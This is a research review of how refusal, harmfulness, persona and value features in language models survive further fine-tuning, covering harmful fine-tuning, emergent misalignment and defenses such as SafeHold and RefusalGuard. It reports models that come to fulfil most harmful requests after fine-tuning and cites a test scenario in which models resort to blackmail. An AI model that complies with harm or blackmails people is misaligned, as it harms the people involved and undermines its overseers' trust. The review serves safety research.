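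These experiments suggest that a feature is likely to remain available, perhaps in a new direction, as long as it is useful on the training data. Otherwise, it may survive a short or gentle run, but noise, weight decay or competition from other features can eventually remove it. A harmfulness feature could persist or disappear, depending on how often the new data require the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. To find out which has happened, a developer should fit the map between checkpoints, or train the new probe, on text that includes harmful requests.

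## Harmfulness and refusal under further training

Harmfulness and refusal are the best-studied value-relevant features, probably for two main reasons. Refusal is easier to measure than most model behaviors, because researchers have large public sets of harmful requests and of harmless requests that resemble them, and another model can judge whether a reply is a refusal. Companies that let customers fine-tune a chat model also have a commercial interest in making sure it doesn't lose its refusals.

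In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in each of 13 open models, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) recount in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. Removing this direction nearly ended refusals of harmful requests, and adding it induced refusals. Later papers dispute that one direction is enough to explain refusal and describe several directions, or a cone of directions.

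### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model can recognize that a request is harmful without being disposed to refuse it, but the usual way of finding a direction doesn't separate the two. Researchers compare activations for harmful and harmless requests, but a well-trained chat model refuses most of the harmful ones and answers most of the harmless ones. The resulting direction could therefore represent harmfulness, the coming refusal or a mixture. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado call theirs a refusal direction, while other researchers call a direction from the same kind of comparison a harmfulness direction. To tell the two apart, researchers need harmful requests that the model accepts, harmless ones that it refuses, or an intervention. The interventions by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, are good evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

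The harmfulness and refusal features probably also form at different times. Distinguishing true statements from false ones, or dangerous acts from safe ones, often helps a model predict pretraining text, but that text contains few occasions to decline a request. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du et al., 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that they largely shared truth directions, but shared refusal directions less. Harmfulness directions may be largely shared too. If so, later fine-tuning could weaken the newer refusal feature while the model still recognizes harm.

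### Training on harmful answers

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned code-writing chat models on harmful requests with compliant answers. Three of the models then complied with 97 to 98 percent of harmful cybersecurity requests. But new probes still separated harmful from harmless requests in the late layers with an AUC above 0.97, about as well as probes on the original models.

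Tian and colleagues point out that success with new probes doesn't prove the original mechanism is intact. The probes may have detected vocabulary instead of harmfulness, because harmful and harmless requests probably use different words.

Other measurements changed a great deal. Across five models, the total probability of 22 ways to begin a refusal fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. The harmfulness directions turned by 54 degrees on average and 72 degrees at most. An angle of 54 degrees is a cosine of 0.59, which is far from both an unchanged direction (1) and chance (about 0). Together with the probe results, this suggests that the feature either moved or was rebuilt, and a map between the checkpoints would be needed to tell which.

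Two of the paper's other results are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning lowered the activation of 44 to 55 percent of the neurons that best indicated harmful requests, but random changes would also lower about half of them. The fine-tuned models also refused 59 percent of the harmless but alarmingly worded questions in the XSTest test set, compared with 4 percent before fine-tuning. If that figure is right, harmful training mostly disconnected refusal from harmfulness rather than removing the ability to refuse. The figure is hard to reconcile with the models' low probability of opening with a refusal, though the two measurements used different requests.

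A refusal can also fail after it has begun. Tian and colleagues looked at 32 harmful requests for which one fine-tuned model's initial probability of refusal was at least 0.9. In 22 cases, the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content.

Their defense, SafeHold, is meant to protect both the start of a refusal and its continuation. It adds two terms to the loss on the customer's data, computed on eight fixed harmful requests:

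loss = *L*(customer's data) + *a* · *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) + *b* · *L*(standard refusal)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model's distribution for the first token of the reply, *p*, and the original model's, *q*. The third is the prediction loss on the full text of a standard refusal, and *a* and *b* are constants. On three tests of harmful coding requests, average compliance was 95 percent without the defense and 23 percent with it. Compliance was 72 percent with only the first-token term and 43 percent with only the full-refusal term.

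SafeHold's loss has no explicit term for directions, but the harmfulness directions turned by only 20 degrees. The probability of opening with a refusal recovered to between 0.34 and 0.77, still below the original range. Yet the defended models complied less often than the original models, which had complied with 52 percent of the same coding requests. The comparison is loose because the internal measurements came from a different set of requests, but a model can evidently become safer than the original without returning to the original's internal state.

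### Drift in the refusal cone

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, give the internal changes a larger role. They model refusal as a cone, which contains every sum of a few directions with weights of zero or more. If the columns of *B*₀ are *k* perpendicular directions of length one that span the original cone, and *B*ₜ is the same for a later checkpoint, then

drift = 1 − ‖*B*₀ᵀ*B*ₜ‖\* / *k*

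Here ‖ ‖\* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. If training keeps one of two directions and replaces the other with one at right angles to both originals, the cosines are 1 and 0, so the drift is 0.5.

They also measure *interference*, the length of the part of an activation change that lies in the refusal subspace, divided by the length of the whole change. If a change has length 5 and its part in the refusal subspace has length 3, the interference is 0.6.

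Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on just ten harmful examples weakened its activations along the original cone, while drift, interference and harmful compliance all rose. Asif and Amiri take the close match between these curves as a sign of tight coupling. The match is weak evidence of causation, because almost any two quantities that change steadily over a short training run will correlate.

RefusalGuard itself provides a better test. It leaves the model's weights frozen and learns small edits to the activations, with a penalty on any part of an edit that lies in the refusal subspace:

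loss = *L*(task) + *c* · average of ‖*P*(*h̃* − *h*)‖²

where *h* and *h̃* are an activation vector before and after the edit, *P* projects onto the refusal subspace, and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. After training on ten harmful examples, two models complied with at most 3 percent of harmful test requests, compared with 68 to 75 percent after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Activation edits without the penalty also damaged refusal, so the penalty seems to matter.

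This is reasonable evidence that harmful fine-tuning does part of its damage along the refusal directions. But the penalty may also have kept the models from learning the examples at all. It reduced Llama's accuracy on school mathematics, which was 67 percent with RefusalGuard and 76 percent with LoRA. The experiment also does not show that preserving the cone guarantees safety under other kinds of training.

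### A preserved direction in a less safe model

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this more general claim. They fine-tuned two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three harmless tasks in turn: completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Over six task orders, average compliance with harmful requests rose from 52 to 69 percent in Mistral and from 6 to 34 percent in Llama. The order mattered a good deal. Llama complied with 10 percent of harmful requests after starting with the science questions, but with an average of 48 percent when the science questions came last.

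The researchers then mixed in 500 *replay* examples, 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers. There are two ways to learn from such examples. In *imitation*, the model learns to produce the supplied answers. In *distillation*, it learns to match the original model's scores for every possible token along those answers. The full loss is

*L* = *L*(task) + *β* · *L*(imitation) + *α* · *L*(distillation)

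Setting *α* and *β* to 0 or 1 gives four combinations, which makes this a factorial experiment. These are the results for Mistral, averaged over three task orders:

| Training | Cosine with original refusal direction | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.000 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Tasks and imitation | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
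| Tasks and distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Tasks and both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 60.5% |

The harmless requests in the last column were chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

Distillation preserved the refusal direction best, but the model still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. Imitation turned the direction by about 44 degrees and almost eliminated harmful compliance. Training on the tasks alone turned it by about 43 degrees but made the model worse, so the turn itself doesn't explain why imitation made the model safer. The combined method kept the direction within about 16 degrees of the original and still reduced harmful compliance to 7 percent. The ranking was the same for Llama, where imitation had the lowest cosine similarity to the original direction (0.827) and the lowest harmful compliance (1.2 percent).

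Imitation was the safest kind of training in that the model fulfilled the fewest harmful requests, but the model also refused two thirds of the difficult harmless ones. Its behavior therefore no longer distinguished well between harmful and harmless requests, even if its activations still encoded the difference. Task scores didn't reflect this problem, since they were similar under all four kinds of training.

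### Why direction and conduct come apart

The simplest reason is that training can change the score at which a model refuses. In the toy network, raising the cut-off from 3.9 to 6 would make the network help with the burglary, which scores 5.6. Lowering it to 1 would make the network also refuse the question about the lights, which scores 1.2. The direction and the scores stay the same in both cases.

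This kind of changed use may explain much of the difference between the two Mistral versions trained with distillation. Their refusal directions had nearly the same cosine with the original and similar lengths before normalization (2.92 and 2.85). But the version that also learned by imitation refused far more requests of both kinds, as a network with a lower cut-off would. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured only one layer of each model, so a change in another layer could also be responsible.

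A second reason is that preserving a model's internal state tends to preserve its faults. The original Mistral complied with 52 percent of harmful requests, and distillation trained the new model to stay close to it. Llama gave few harmful answers before distillation, but it refused 72 percent of the difficult harmless requests, and 75 percent afterward.

The cosine also measures only how far a direction has turned, not which way. Two directions that are 43 and 44 degrees from the original can be as much as 87 degrees from each other. Training on the tasks alone and training with imitation may therefore have produced quite different directions in Mistral, even though their cosines were almost the same.

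Finally, refusal may stop depending on the direction being tracked. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed each model's own refusal direction, the original Llama lost 69 percent of its refusals, the distilled version lost 71 percent, and the version trained by imitation lost only 6 percent. The gap between the two trained versions reappeared with three random seeds. It was smaller in Mistral, which lost 32 percent after distillation and 19 percent after imitation. Training on refusals rewards any mechanism that produces them, so it may have given Llama another way to produce refusals. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado caution that a single different direction, or the same kind of direction at another layer, could still be responsible. They tested 60 requests and relied on an automated judge.

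This also helps reconcile the replay results with RefusalGuard's. When the new data train the model to comply with harmful requests, suppressing the old refusal signal may be an easy way to reduce the loss, and preventing that suppression helps. But the model can keep refusing even after the old direction changes if the data contain refusals. Drift is therefore a useful warning sign after harmful fine-tuning but a poor general measure of safety.

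### Repairs that use the old direction

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, used the original models' refusal directions to repair versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. They suggest that fine-tuning preserves a shared geometric structure for refusal. However, a fine-tuned model may start refusing again when it receives the original model's refusal direction even if the concept did not survive fine-tuning.

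The SPECTRA method changes the weights at a selected layer so that the layer writes more strongly along the old direction. The amount it adds depends on how much of the layer's output already lies along that direction, within a subspace that is active on harmful requests. Because the method amplifies an existing signal, its success is more informative than if it had pushed every activation towards refusal by the same amount.

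The clearest case is Gemma 2 fine-tuned for finance. Before the repair, it complied with 21 percent of plainly worded harmful requests and 72 percent of harmful financial ones. Afterwards, the figures were 0 and 7 percent. Its false refusals on ordinary instructions rose by only 1.3 percentage points, the largest increase among the five models. Indiscriminate refusal would have raised them much more, so the fine-tuned model must still distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones. Its later layers must also still respond to the old direction. However, ordinary instructions are an easier test than the difficult harmless requests in the replay study.

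The Llama 2 results provide less evidence about restoring lost refusals, because all three versions already refused every plainly worded harmful request in the test. The gains were against deliberate attacks and on domain-specific requests, and they varied. The finance version did not improve on two of the five attack and domain tests.

Chhabra and colleagues also compared the original Llama 2 with its medical version, and their measurements suggest that fine-tuning changed the refusal geometry. Harmful and harmless requests became less well separated along the original refusal direction. On harmful requests, the layer's output along that direction fell by roughly a quarter, almost entirely because earlier layers passed it a weaker signal, not because its own weights had changed. SPECTRA compensates for the weaker signal later in the network. In all five models, the layer or token position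 that gave the best refusal direction also changed.

In a simpler version of the repair, the old direction worked better than the medical model's own. One type of automated attack succeeded 31 percent of the time before the repair, 25 percent after a repair with the model's own direction, and 4 percent after a repair with the old one. The team traced this advantage mainly to the token positions the directions came from, rather than to the old concept still being the right one. They had taken the old direction from the last token of the prompt, where the reply begins, and the new one from four tokens earlier. At the last token, strengthening the old direction affected harmful requests much more selectively.

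A successful repair is good evidence that parts of the old mechanism remain usable, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model was still using them in the same way. The repaired models had also been trained on medical, legal and financial material. The repairs may not work as well on models that were trained on harmful answers and whose harmfulness directions have turned by 54 degrees.

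## Character traits and stated values under further training

A trait such as sycophancy, or a value such as concern for animals, affects many more kinds of conversation than refusal does, so it is harder to tell whether training has preserved it. Researchers measure traits and values either inside the model or in its answers, and the two methods can give different results.

### Measuring a trait inside and outside the model

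To measure a trait inside a model, researchers compare average activations, as they do to find a harmfulness direction, but they use activations from the model's responses instead of the user's requests. The model answers the same questions with and without the trait, and the difference between the two averages is the trait's direction, *v*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version called *persona vectors*, which needs only a plain-language description of the trait. A response's trait score is its projection on *v*. Developers can also use *v* to screen fine-tuning data, by flagging examples whose activations differ from the original model's along *v*.

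To measure a trait from a model's outputs, researchers ask the model questions and score the answers with either another language model or a fixed answer key. For example, they might ask about immigration, or ask whether the model agrees with a narcissistic statement.

The two measurements can disagree for several reasons. Responses with the trait may also differ in vocabulary or tone, so *v* may partly represent style. Later layers may use the trait's direction differently after training. Training can also change answers in ways that have little to do with values, for example by teaching the model to begin opinions with a disclaimer.

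### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured both representations and behavior. They had three chat models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions for each role, giving 1,200 responses per role. They kept the responses that another model judged to be in character and averaged the activations for each role. These averages varied most along a direction with roles such as bard and ghost at one end and reviewer and consultant at the other. The models' ordinary assistant persona was near the consultant end. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for that persona minus the average over all the roles the model fully adopted.

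To find out whether the axis exists before post-training, the team ran the Gemma 2 27B chat model's responses through its base model. The main directions of variation were nearly identical in the two models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a ghost and a consultant use different words, and a base model would encode that difference anyway. As a better test, the team steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the chat models' axes and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The direction therefore already had a related meaning in the base models, and post-training probably added associations such as being an AI.

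A model's position on the axis can also shift within a conversation, with no change to its weights. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant persona when the topic was coding or writing, but moved away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a reply's position, but only about 10 percent in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. So the position seems to depend more on the current message than on accumulated drift, although each message also depends on the conversation before it.

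The team had each model play a role for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. The model's position during the first turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), accounting for 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The angel and demon roles, for example, are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues also intervened on the axis with *activation capping*:

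*h* (new) = *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* has length one and *τ* is the lowest projection allowed. If *τ* is 4 and the projection is 1.5, the formula adds 2.5 along the axis, while a projection of 6 does not change. In two models, capping activations in several layers reduced harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of ability. The team chose the settings using the same tests, so the figure may slightly overstate the reduction, but the result is good evidence that the axis affects behavior.

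### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Other researchers reproduced it with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Researchers usually test for it by asking a model eight harmless questions many times and having another model rate each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

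One explanation is that narrow training strengthens a persona the model already has. A text that gives reckless financial advice probably has a reckless author, and a model can predict such text better by imitating that kind of author in general. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Miles Wang and colleagues used SAEs to find persona features that control the effect, and that a "toxic persona" feature predicted it best. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different data ended up with similar misalignment directions. That is easier to explain if the direction already existed than if fine-tuning on each dataset created a new one. But an SAE fitted before fine-tuning can only find features from the original model, so using one favours the explanation that the persona already existed.

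In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect depends on post-training. They trained separate LoRA adapters on the harmful medical and financial advice, using the base version of Qwen3-14B, and then added each adapter to the post-trained version, a method they call *grafting*. At normal strength, the grafted models gave almost no misaligned answers. With the medical adapter at three times normal strength, 15.8 percent of answers were misaligned, close to the 15.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning of the post-trained model. With the financial adapter at two and a half times normal strength, 12.2 percent were misaligned, compared with 17.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

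Nutter and colleagues conclude that the base model already has what it needs to generalize in this way. Their result shows that the effect doesn't require post-training, but they measured only behaviour, and an adapter trained on the base model could still have built a new feature. Lu and colleagues found persona directions in base models, and together the two results favour the view that fine-tuning strengthens existing features rather than building new ones. A direct test would have to track the features through fine-tuning.

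Turner and colleagues had reported that misalignment appears abruptly during training. They used an adapter of rank one, which changes a weight matrix by

Δ*W* = *b* *a*ᵀ

It reads its input along a single direction, *a*, and writes its output along another, *b*. Researchers can therefore check whether *b* suddenly turns, as it might in a phase change. If *b*ₜ is the vector at step *t*, they compute

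cos(*b*ₜ₋₅ − *b*ₜ, *b*ₜ₊₅ − *b*ₜ)

This is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and 1 if it has reversed.

Rao and colleagues (July 2026) question both the transition and how robust the effect is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions with either risky or safe answers, alternating between the two kinds in three phases. Risky answers did cause misalignment. About 40 safe examples then seemed to remove it, and further training on risky answers didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched their lengths, they could misalign the model again. The model's apparent quick recovery and later resistance to misalignment therefore depended partly on the difference in answer length.

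The study found no repeatable transition either. The turning measure spiked around step 200 of the first phase but not in later phases, and the researchers saw no match between the spike and the misalignment rate. This is fairly weak evidence against the earlier claim, because the spike came from a rank-one adapter, while the misalignment rates cited for comparison came from a larger one. The study also covered only one model.

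Rao and colleagues measured behavior and adapter weights, but not activations, so their results don't test whether persona features cause the effect. They also saw no strong misalignment on a standard set of harmful requests. The fine-tuning changed how the model answered harmless questions, but its handling of harmful ones changed little, so a persona can evidently change without much change in refusal.

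### Which stage sets a model's stated values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured only behavior. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The drift for a stance is its average probability at the end of a training stage minus its average probability at the start.

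Supervised fine-tuning had a large, early effect that depended on the dataset. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written instructions, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both results match the data, since 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

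Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values, though "stated values" is more accurate. A base model hardly answers questions, so the first stage that teaches it to answer will naturally have a large influence on what it says. A neutral answer may also come from a learned habit of declining to take sides.

They then applied three kinds of preference training. PPO uses reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. DPO makes a similar comparison within its loss. SimPO drops the starting model and instead requires a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers. The team reports that standard preference data caused "minimal to no" drift, and suggests that the two answers in each pair usually express the same values. To test this, they created pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it.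 This table shows the change in the probability of supportive answers on immigration:

| Preference data | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (UltraFeedback) | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Created pairs, supportive answer preferred | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

Only DPO fits the explanation on this topic. PPO and SimPO moved the model no further with the created pairs than with the standard ones, though the starting models may have differed. SimPO with standard data also raised support on climate change by 0.27, so "minimal to no" is too strong. Supervised fine-tuning still had more influence overall, but some combinations of data and algorithm in later stages can shift stated values considerably.

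### Training objectives and persona drift

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (January 2026) asked whether the training objective affects how far a persona drifts when the data are harmless. They fine-tuned chat models on the same data with six objectives, then measured how often the models endorsed statements typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The paper refers to a "latent persona", but they measured only the models' behavior.

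With Llama-3.1-8B trained on school mathematics, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance until the training reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. At that point, models trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning or DPO endorsed the statements more often. So did models trained with *inoculation prompting*, in which some training prompts explicitly ask for bad behavior so that the model associates it with the request. Two objectives showed almost no drift. One adds a penalty to the task loss for diverging from the original model's predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The other is ORPO, which combines imitation of the preferred answer with a term that increases its probability relative to a rejected one:

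loss = *L*(preferred) − *λ* · log σ(log *p*(preferred) − log *p*(rejected))

A penalty on change should reduce drift, and PPO's penalty may have done so in some of Bhatia and colleagues' runs. But it is somewhat surprising that the KL penalty worked so well with a weight of only 0.001. ORPO taught the task less effectively than inoculation prompting, with the model solving 60.0 percent of the mathematics problems after 800,000 tokens, compared with 73.5 percent. Some of ORPO's stability may therefore come from learning less. Its rejected answers also included unsafe ones, which provided a safety signal that plain supervised fine-tuning lacked, though DPO had the same signal and still drifted.

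All the models were mid-sized and trained with LoRA, and the questions covered only three unpleasant traits. Scores for truthfulness and toxicity stayed fairly stable, so the drift wasn't a general decline in behavior. In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) also report that models' cultural values shifted after fine-tuning on mathematics, medicine or law, again based only on the models' answers.

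### Beliefs grafted across checkpoints

Nutter and colleagues developed grafting mainly for *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which a model learns a belief or value from invented documents that describe it. Developers would ideally add such documents before post-training, but then have to repeat post-training to see the effect. Grafting reuses the post-training they already have:

*θ*(grafted) = *θ*(post-trained) + [*θ*(base, after the documents) − *θ*(base)]

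where *θ* stands for the weights. In one case, the documents described an AI that cares about animal welfare. The team trained an adapter on OLMo-3-32B before its post-training and added it to later checkpoints, taken after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The value appeared in the model's answers at each of these stages, though usually less strongly than when the team trained the post-trained model directly. The final instruction-following model scored 42 out of 100 with the graft and 57 with direct training. Post-training therefore can't have changed the model's internal coordinates so much that it could no longer use the earlier update.

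A version of the experiment with Qwen3-14B comes close to directly testing whether post-training erodes a value. The team trained all the weights on the animal-welfare documents and then post-trained the model on 200,000 examples, after which it scored 46, compared with 29 for a control model that had never seen the documents. When they instead added the weight change from training on the documents after post-training, the model scored 72. Post-training seems to have weakened the value considerably without removing it.

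The same comparison gave a starker result for a 120-billion-weight Nemotron model that other researchers had trained on documents about good conduct. The test was a scenario in which the model can resort to blackmail:

| Stage | Control | Documents before post-training | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before supervised fine-tuning | 19% | 0% | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
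| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning undid most of the improvement, which fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that this stage has the largest effect on stated values. No post-training followed the graft, so its low rates don't show that it would last.

The animal welfare and blackmail results concern only conduct. Nutter and colleagues measured both conduct and representations for factual beliefs. They trained probes on the original models to separate true from false statements about subjects such as cities and translations. They then applied the same probes, without retraining them, to models that had learned one of four behaviors from documents. They also asked the models whether various things were real. Direct training on a post-trained model made it more likely to answer that things the documents never mentioned were real. Qwen3-14B's probability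 that Harry Potter is real rose from 1 to 55 percent with direct training and to 25 percent with a graft.

The table gives averages over the four behaviors. Each gap is the difference in percentage points between the scores for real and made-up things. The AUC, multiplied by 100, measures the separation of real things from both made-up and well-known fictional ones.

| Model | Gap in answers | Gap in probe scores | Probe AUC |
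|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 87 | 30 | 84 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct training | 31 | 10 | 65 |
| Qwen3-14B, graft | 70 | 19 | 75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, original | 78 | 29 | 84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, direct training | 23 | 11 | 82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, graft | 66 | 21 | 83 |

In Qwen, the measurements broadly indicate that direct training did more damage. In Llama, direct training reduced the gap in answers from 78 points to 23. The gap in probe scores also shrank, so the representation did change, but the probe's ranking was hardly affected, and real things still tended to score higher than unreal ones.

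The change seems to be partly in how the Llama model used the distinction, since the model still encoded much of it but no longer expressed it. However, the probes were applied to plain statements, while the answers were responses to questions, so the different texts may explain some of the disagreement between them. On ordinary statements about cities and translations, the frozen probes kept an average AUC above 0.96 in both directly trained models. The general truth direction therefore survived, even though the models became much worse at saying what was real.

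## From stable features to persisting values

The Llama model called unreal things real even though its truth direction survived, so a stable feature alone doesn't show that the behaviour based on it will last. What else is needed for behaviour to last is easiest to see in an agent with an explicit goal. De Blanc analysed such an agent in his paper on ontological crises, which occur when an agent replaces the world model that defines its goal.

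### Translating a goal into a new world model

In de Blanc's setting, a world model has a finite number of states. A matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability that action *x* takes the agent from one state to another, and a matrix *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state. The programmer has assigned a utility *U* to every state of the old model, *O*₀. The agent now has a better model, *O*₁, whose states have no utilities.

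de Blanc's proposal is to construct a map *φ* from the new states to the old ones and give each new state *s* the utility

*U*(*φ*(*s*))

If *φ* matches a new state to two old ones with probability ½ each, the new state gets the average of their utilities. To find *φ*, de Blanc adds a second map, *φ*⁻¹, from the old states to the new ones, and looks for a pair that lets each model simulate the other:

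*φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ* ≈ *T*₁ˣ and *A*₀*φ* ≈ *A*₁

The same must hold with the two models exchanged. In words, if one translates a new state into the old model, takes an action there and translates the result back, the outcome should match what the new model predicts directly. A search program adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. (The paper's printed formula also puts *φ*⁻¹ into the terms for observations, but this must be a slip, because the matrix sizes don't fit.)

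In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search. The last column applies the same map to a goal that de Blanc didn't consider, standing in the third of the four old cells.

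| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility, goal is the right end | Utility, goal is old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the translation agrees with common sense. For the other goal, it gives the middle cell half the utility, and the old goal gives no basis for judging whether that is right. The translation also loses information. When the middle cell is mapped to the old model and back, it has only a 28 percent chance of returning to itself.

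de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it isn't computationally feasible for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. An agent could avoid the whole problem by having goals only about its own sensory input, which means the same under any world model. de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers care about the world, and such an agent might manipulate its input instead.

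### What a trained network has instead

The closest counterpart to *φ* is the linear map that researchers fit from a new checkpoint's activations to an old one's. Applying an old harmfulness probe after this map is like computing *U*(*φ*(*s*)), since both translate the new state and then score it with the old function. Researchers can run the same text through both checkpoints to find which activations correspond, whereas de Blanc had to work out the correspondence from the structure of the two models.

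But the map is the researchers' tool. The network itself has no explicit *U* and no step that would translate one.

The matrices *T*ˣ have no obvious counterpart in a comparison of probes, either. Two checkpoints could classify the same requests as harmful and still differ in what they predict would happen if the model helped. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) may eventually help. It predicts that each layer of a network encodes a world model in a form such as a transducer, a machine whose internal state changes with each input and determines its output. One could match the states and transitions of two transducers much as de Blanc does. So far this is only a prediction about networks, and nobody has extracted such a machine from a chat model and traced its values through retraining.

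### Three conditions

Inferring a persisting value from a stable feature requires three premises. The network must still represent the concept (*representation*), the concept must still be connected to whatever guides the network's actions (*connection*), and the concept must sort new cases as it did before (*sorting*). Each can fail while the other two hold. Suppose a model warns users about poisonous mushrooms, and a developer then trains it further.

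The feature loses its connection to the model's behavior if the developer trains the model on identification quizzes and it learns to reply with only the species name. The model may still encode which mushrooms are poisonous, and classify new ones correctly, but it doesn't warn the user. Probes can't detect this, but patching or steering the feature before and after training can. This may have happened in the code models that complied with harmful requests even though probes could still distinguish those requests from harmless ones.

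Sorting fails if the developer trains the model on recipes and it comes to treat morels as safe. Morels are toxic raw and usually edible when cooked. The feature may keep the same direction, and the warnings may still depend on it, but the model no longer warns someone who asks about a raw morel salad. A test on death caps and button mushrooms would not reveal the change. To find it, researchers need to test both checkpoints on new cases where the old and new versions of the concept might differ, and compare the probe scores as well as the answers.

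Representation is the hardest to separate from connection and sorting. After training on chemistry, the model might stop encoding "poisonous" and instead encode "contains a toxin on the developer's list", and base its warnings on that. If the list is complete, the warnings for real mushrooms stay the same. Strictly speaking, connection and sorting then hold for the new concept and not the original. A fresh probe for "poisonous" would still succeed, as would a linear map between the checkpoints, because both concepts pick out the same mushrooms. Only a case where the concepts differ, such as an invented mushroom with an unlisted toxin, could reveal the change. This failure matters less for conduct than the other two, at least while the list stays the same.

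The sorting condition should allow changes that come from better information about the cases, but not changes in what counts as poisonous. If the model learns that a mushroom species people have long eaten causes kidney failure, it should start warning about it. The distinction is fairly clear in this example, but much less clear for a concept such as harm, where learning more about the world can also change one's view of what harm is.

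### The case for persistence

The simplest argument for persistence is that training keeps features that help prediction, and a better world model would presumably still need to distinguish harmful from harmless and true from false.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a more ambitious argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Drawing on comparisons between separately trained networks, they propose that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggest three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. If this is right, a network that rebuilds its concepts will probably end up with concepts similar to those of other capable networks.

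Huh and colleagues also prove a version of this for an idealized world in which each observation corresponds to exactly one event. They consider networks that learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. The best representation *f* then satisfies

*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))] + constant

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur together. If they do so four times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is log 4, or 1.39. Photographs of events and descriptions of the same events would have the same statistics, so a network trained on either would learn the same dot products. Real photographs and descriptions contain different information, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover this.

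"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. For each captioned picture, it measured the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in one model and the ten nearest in the other. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means the two models shared fewer than two of the ten neighbours on average. The paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

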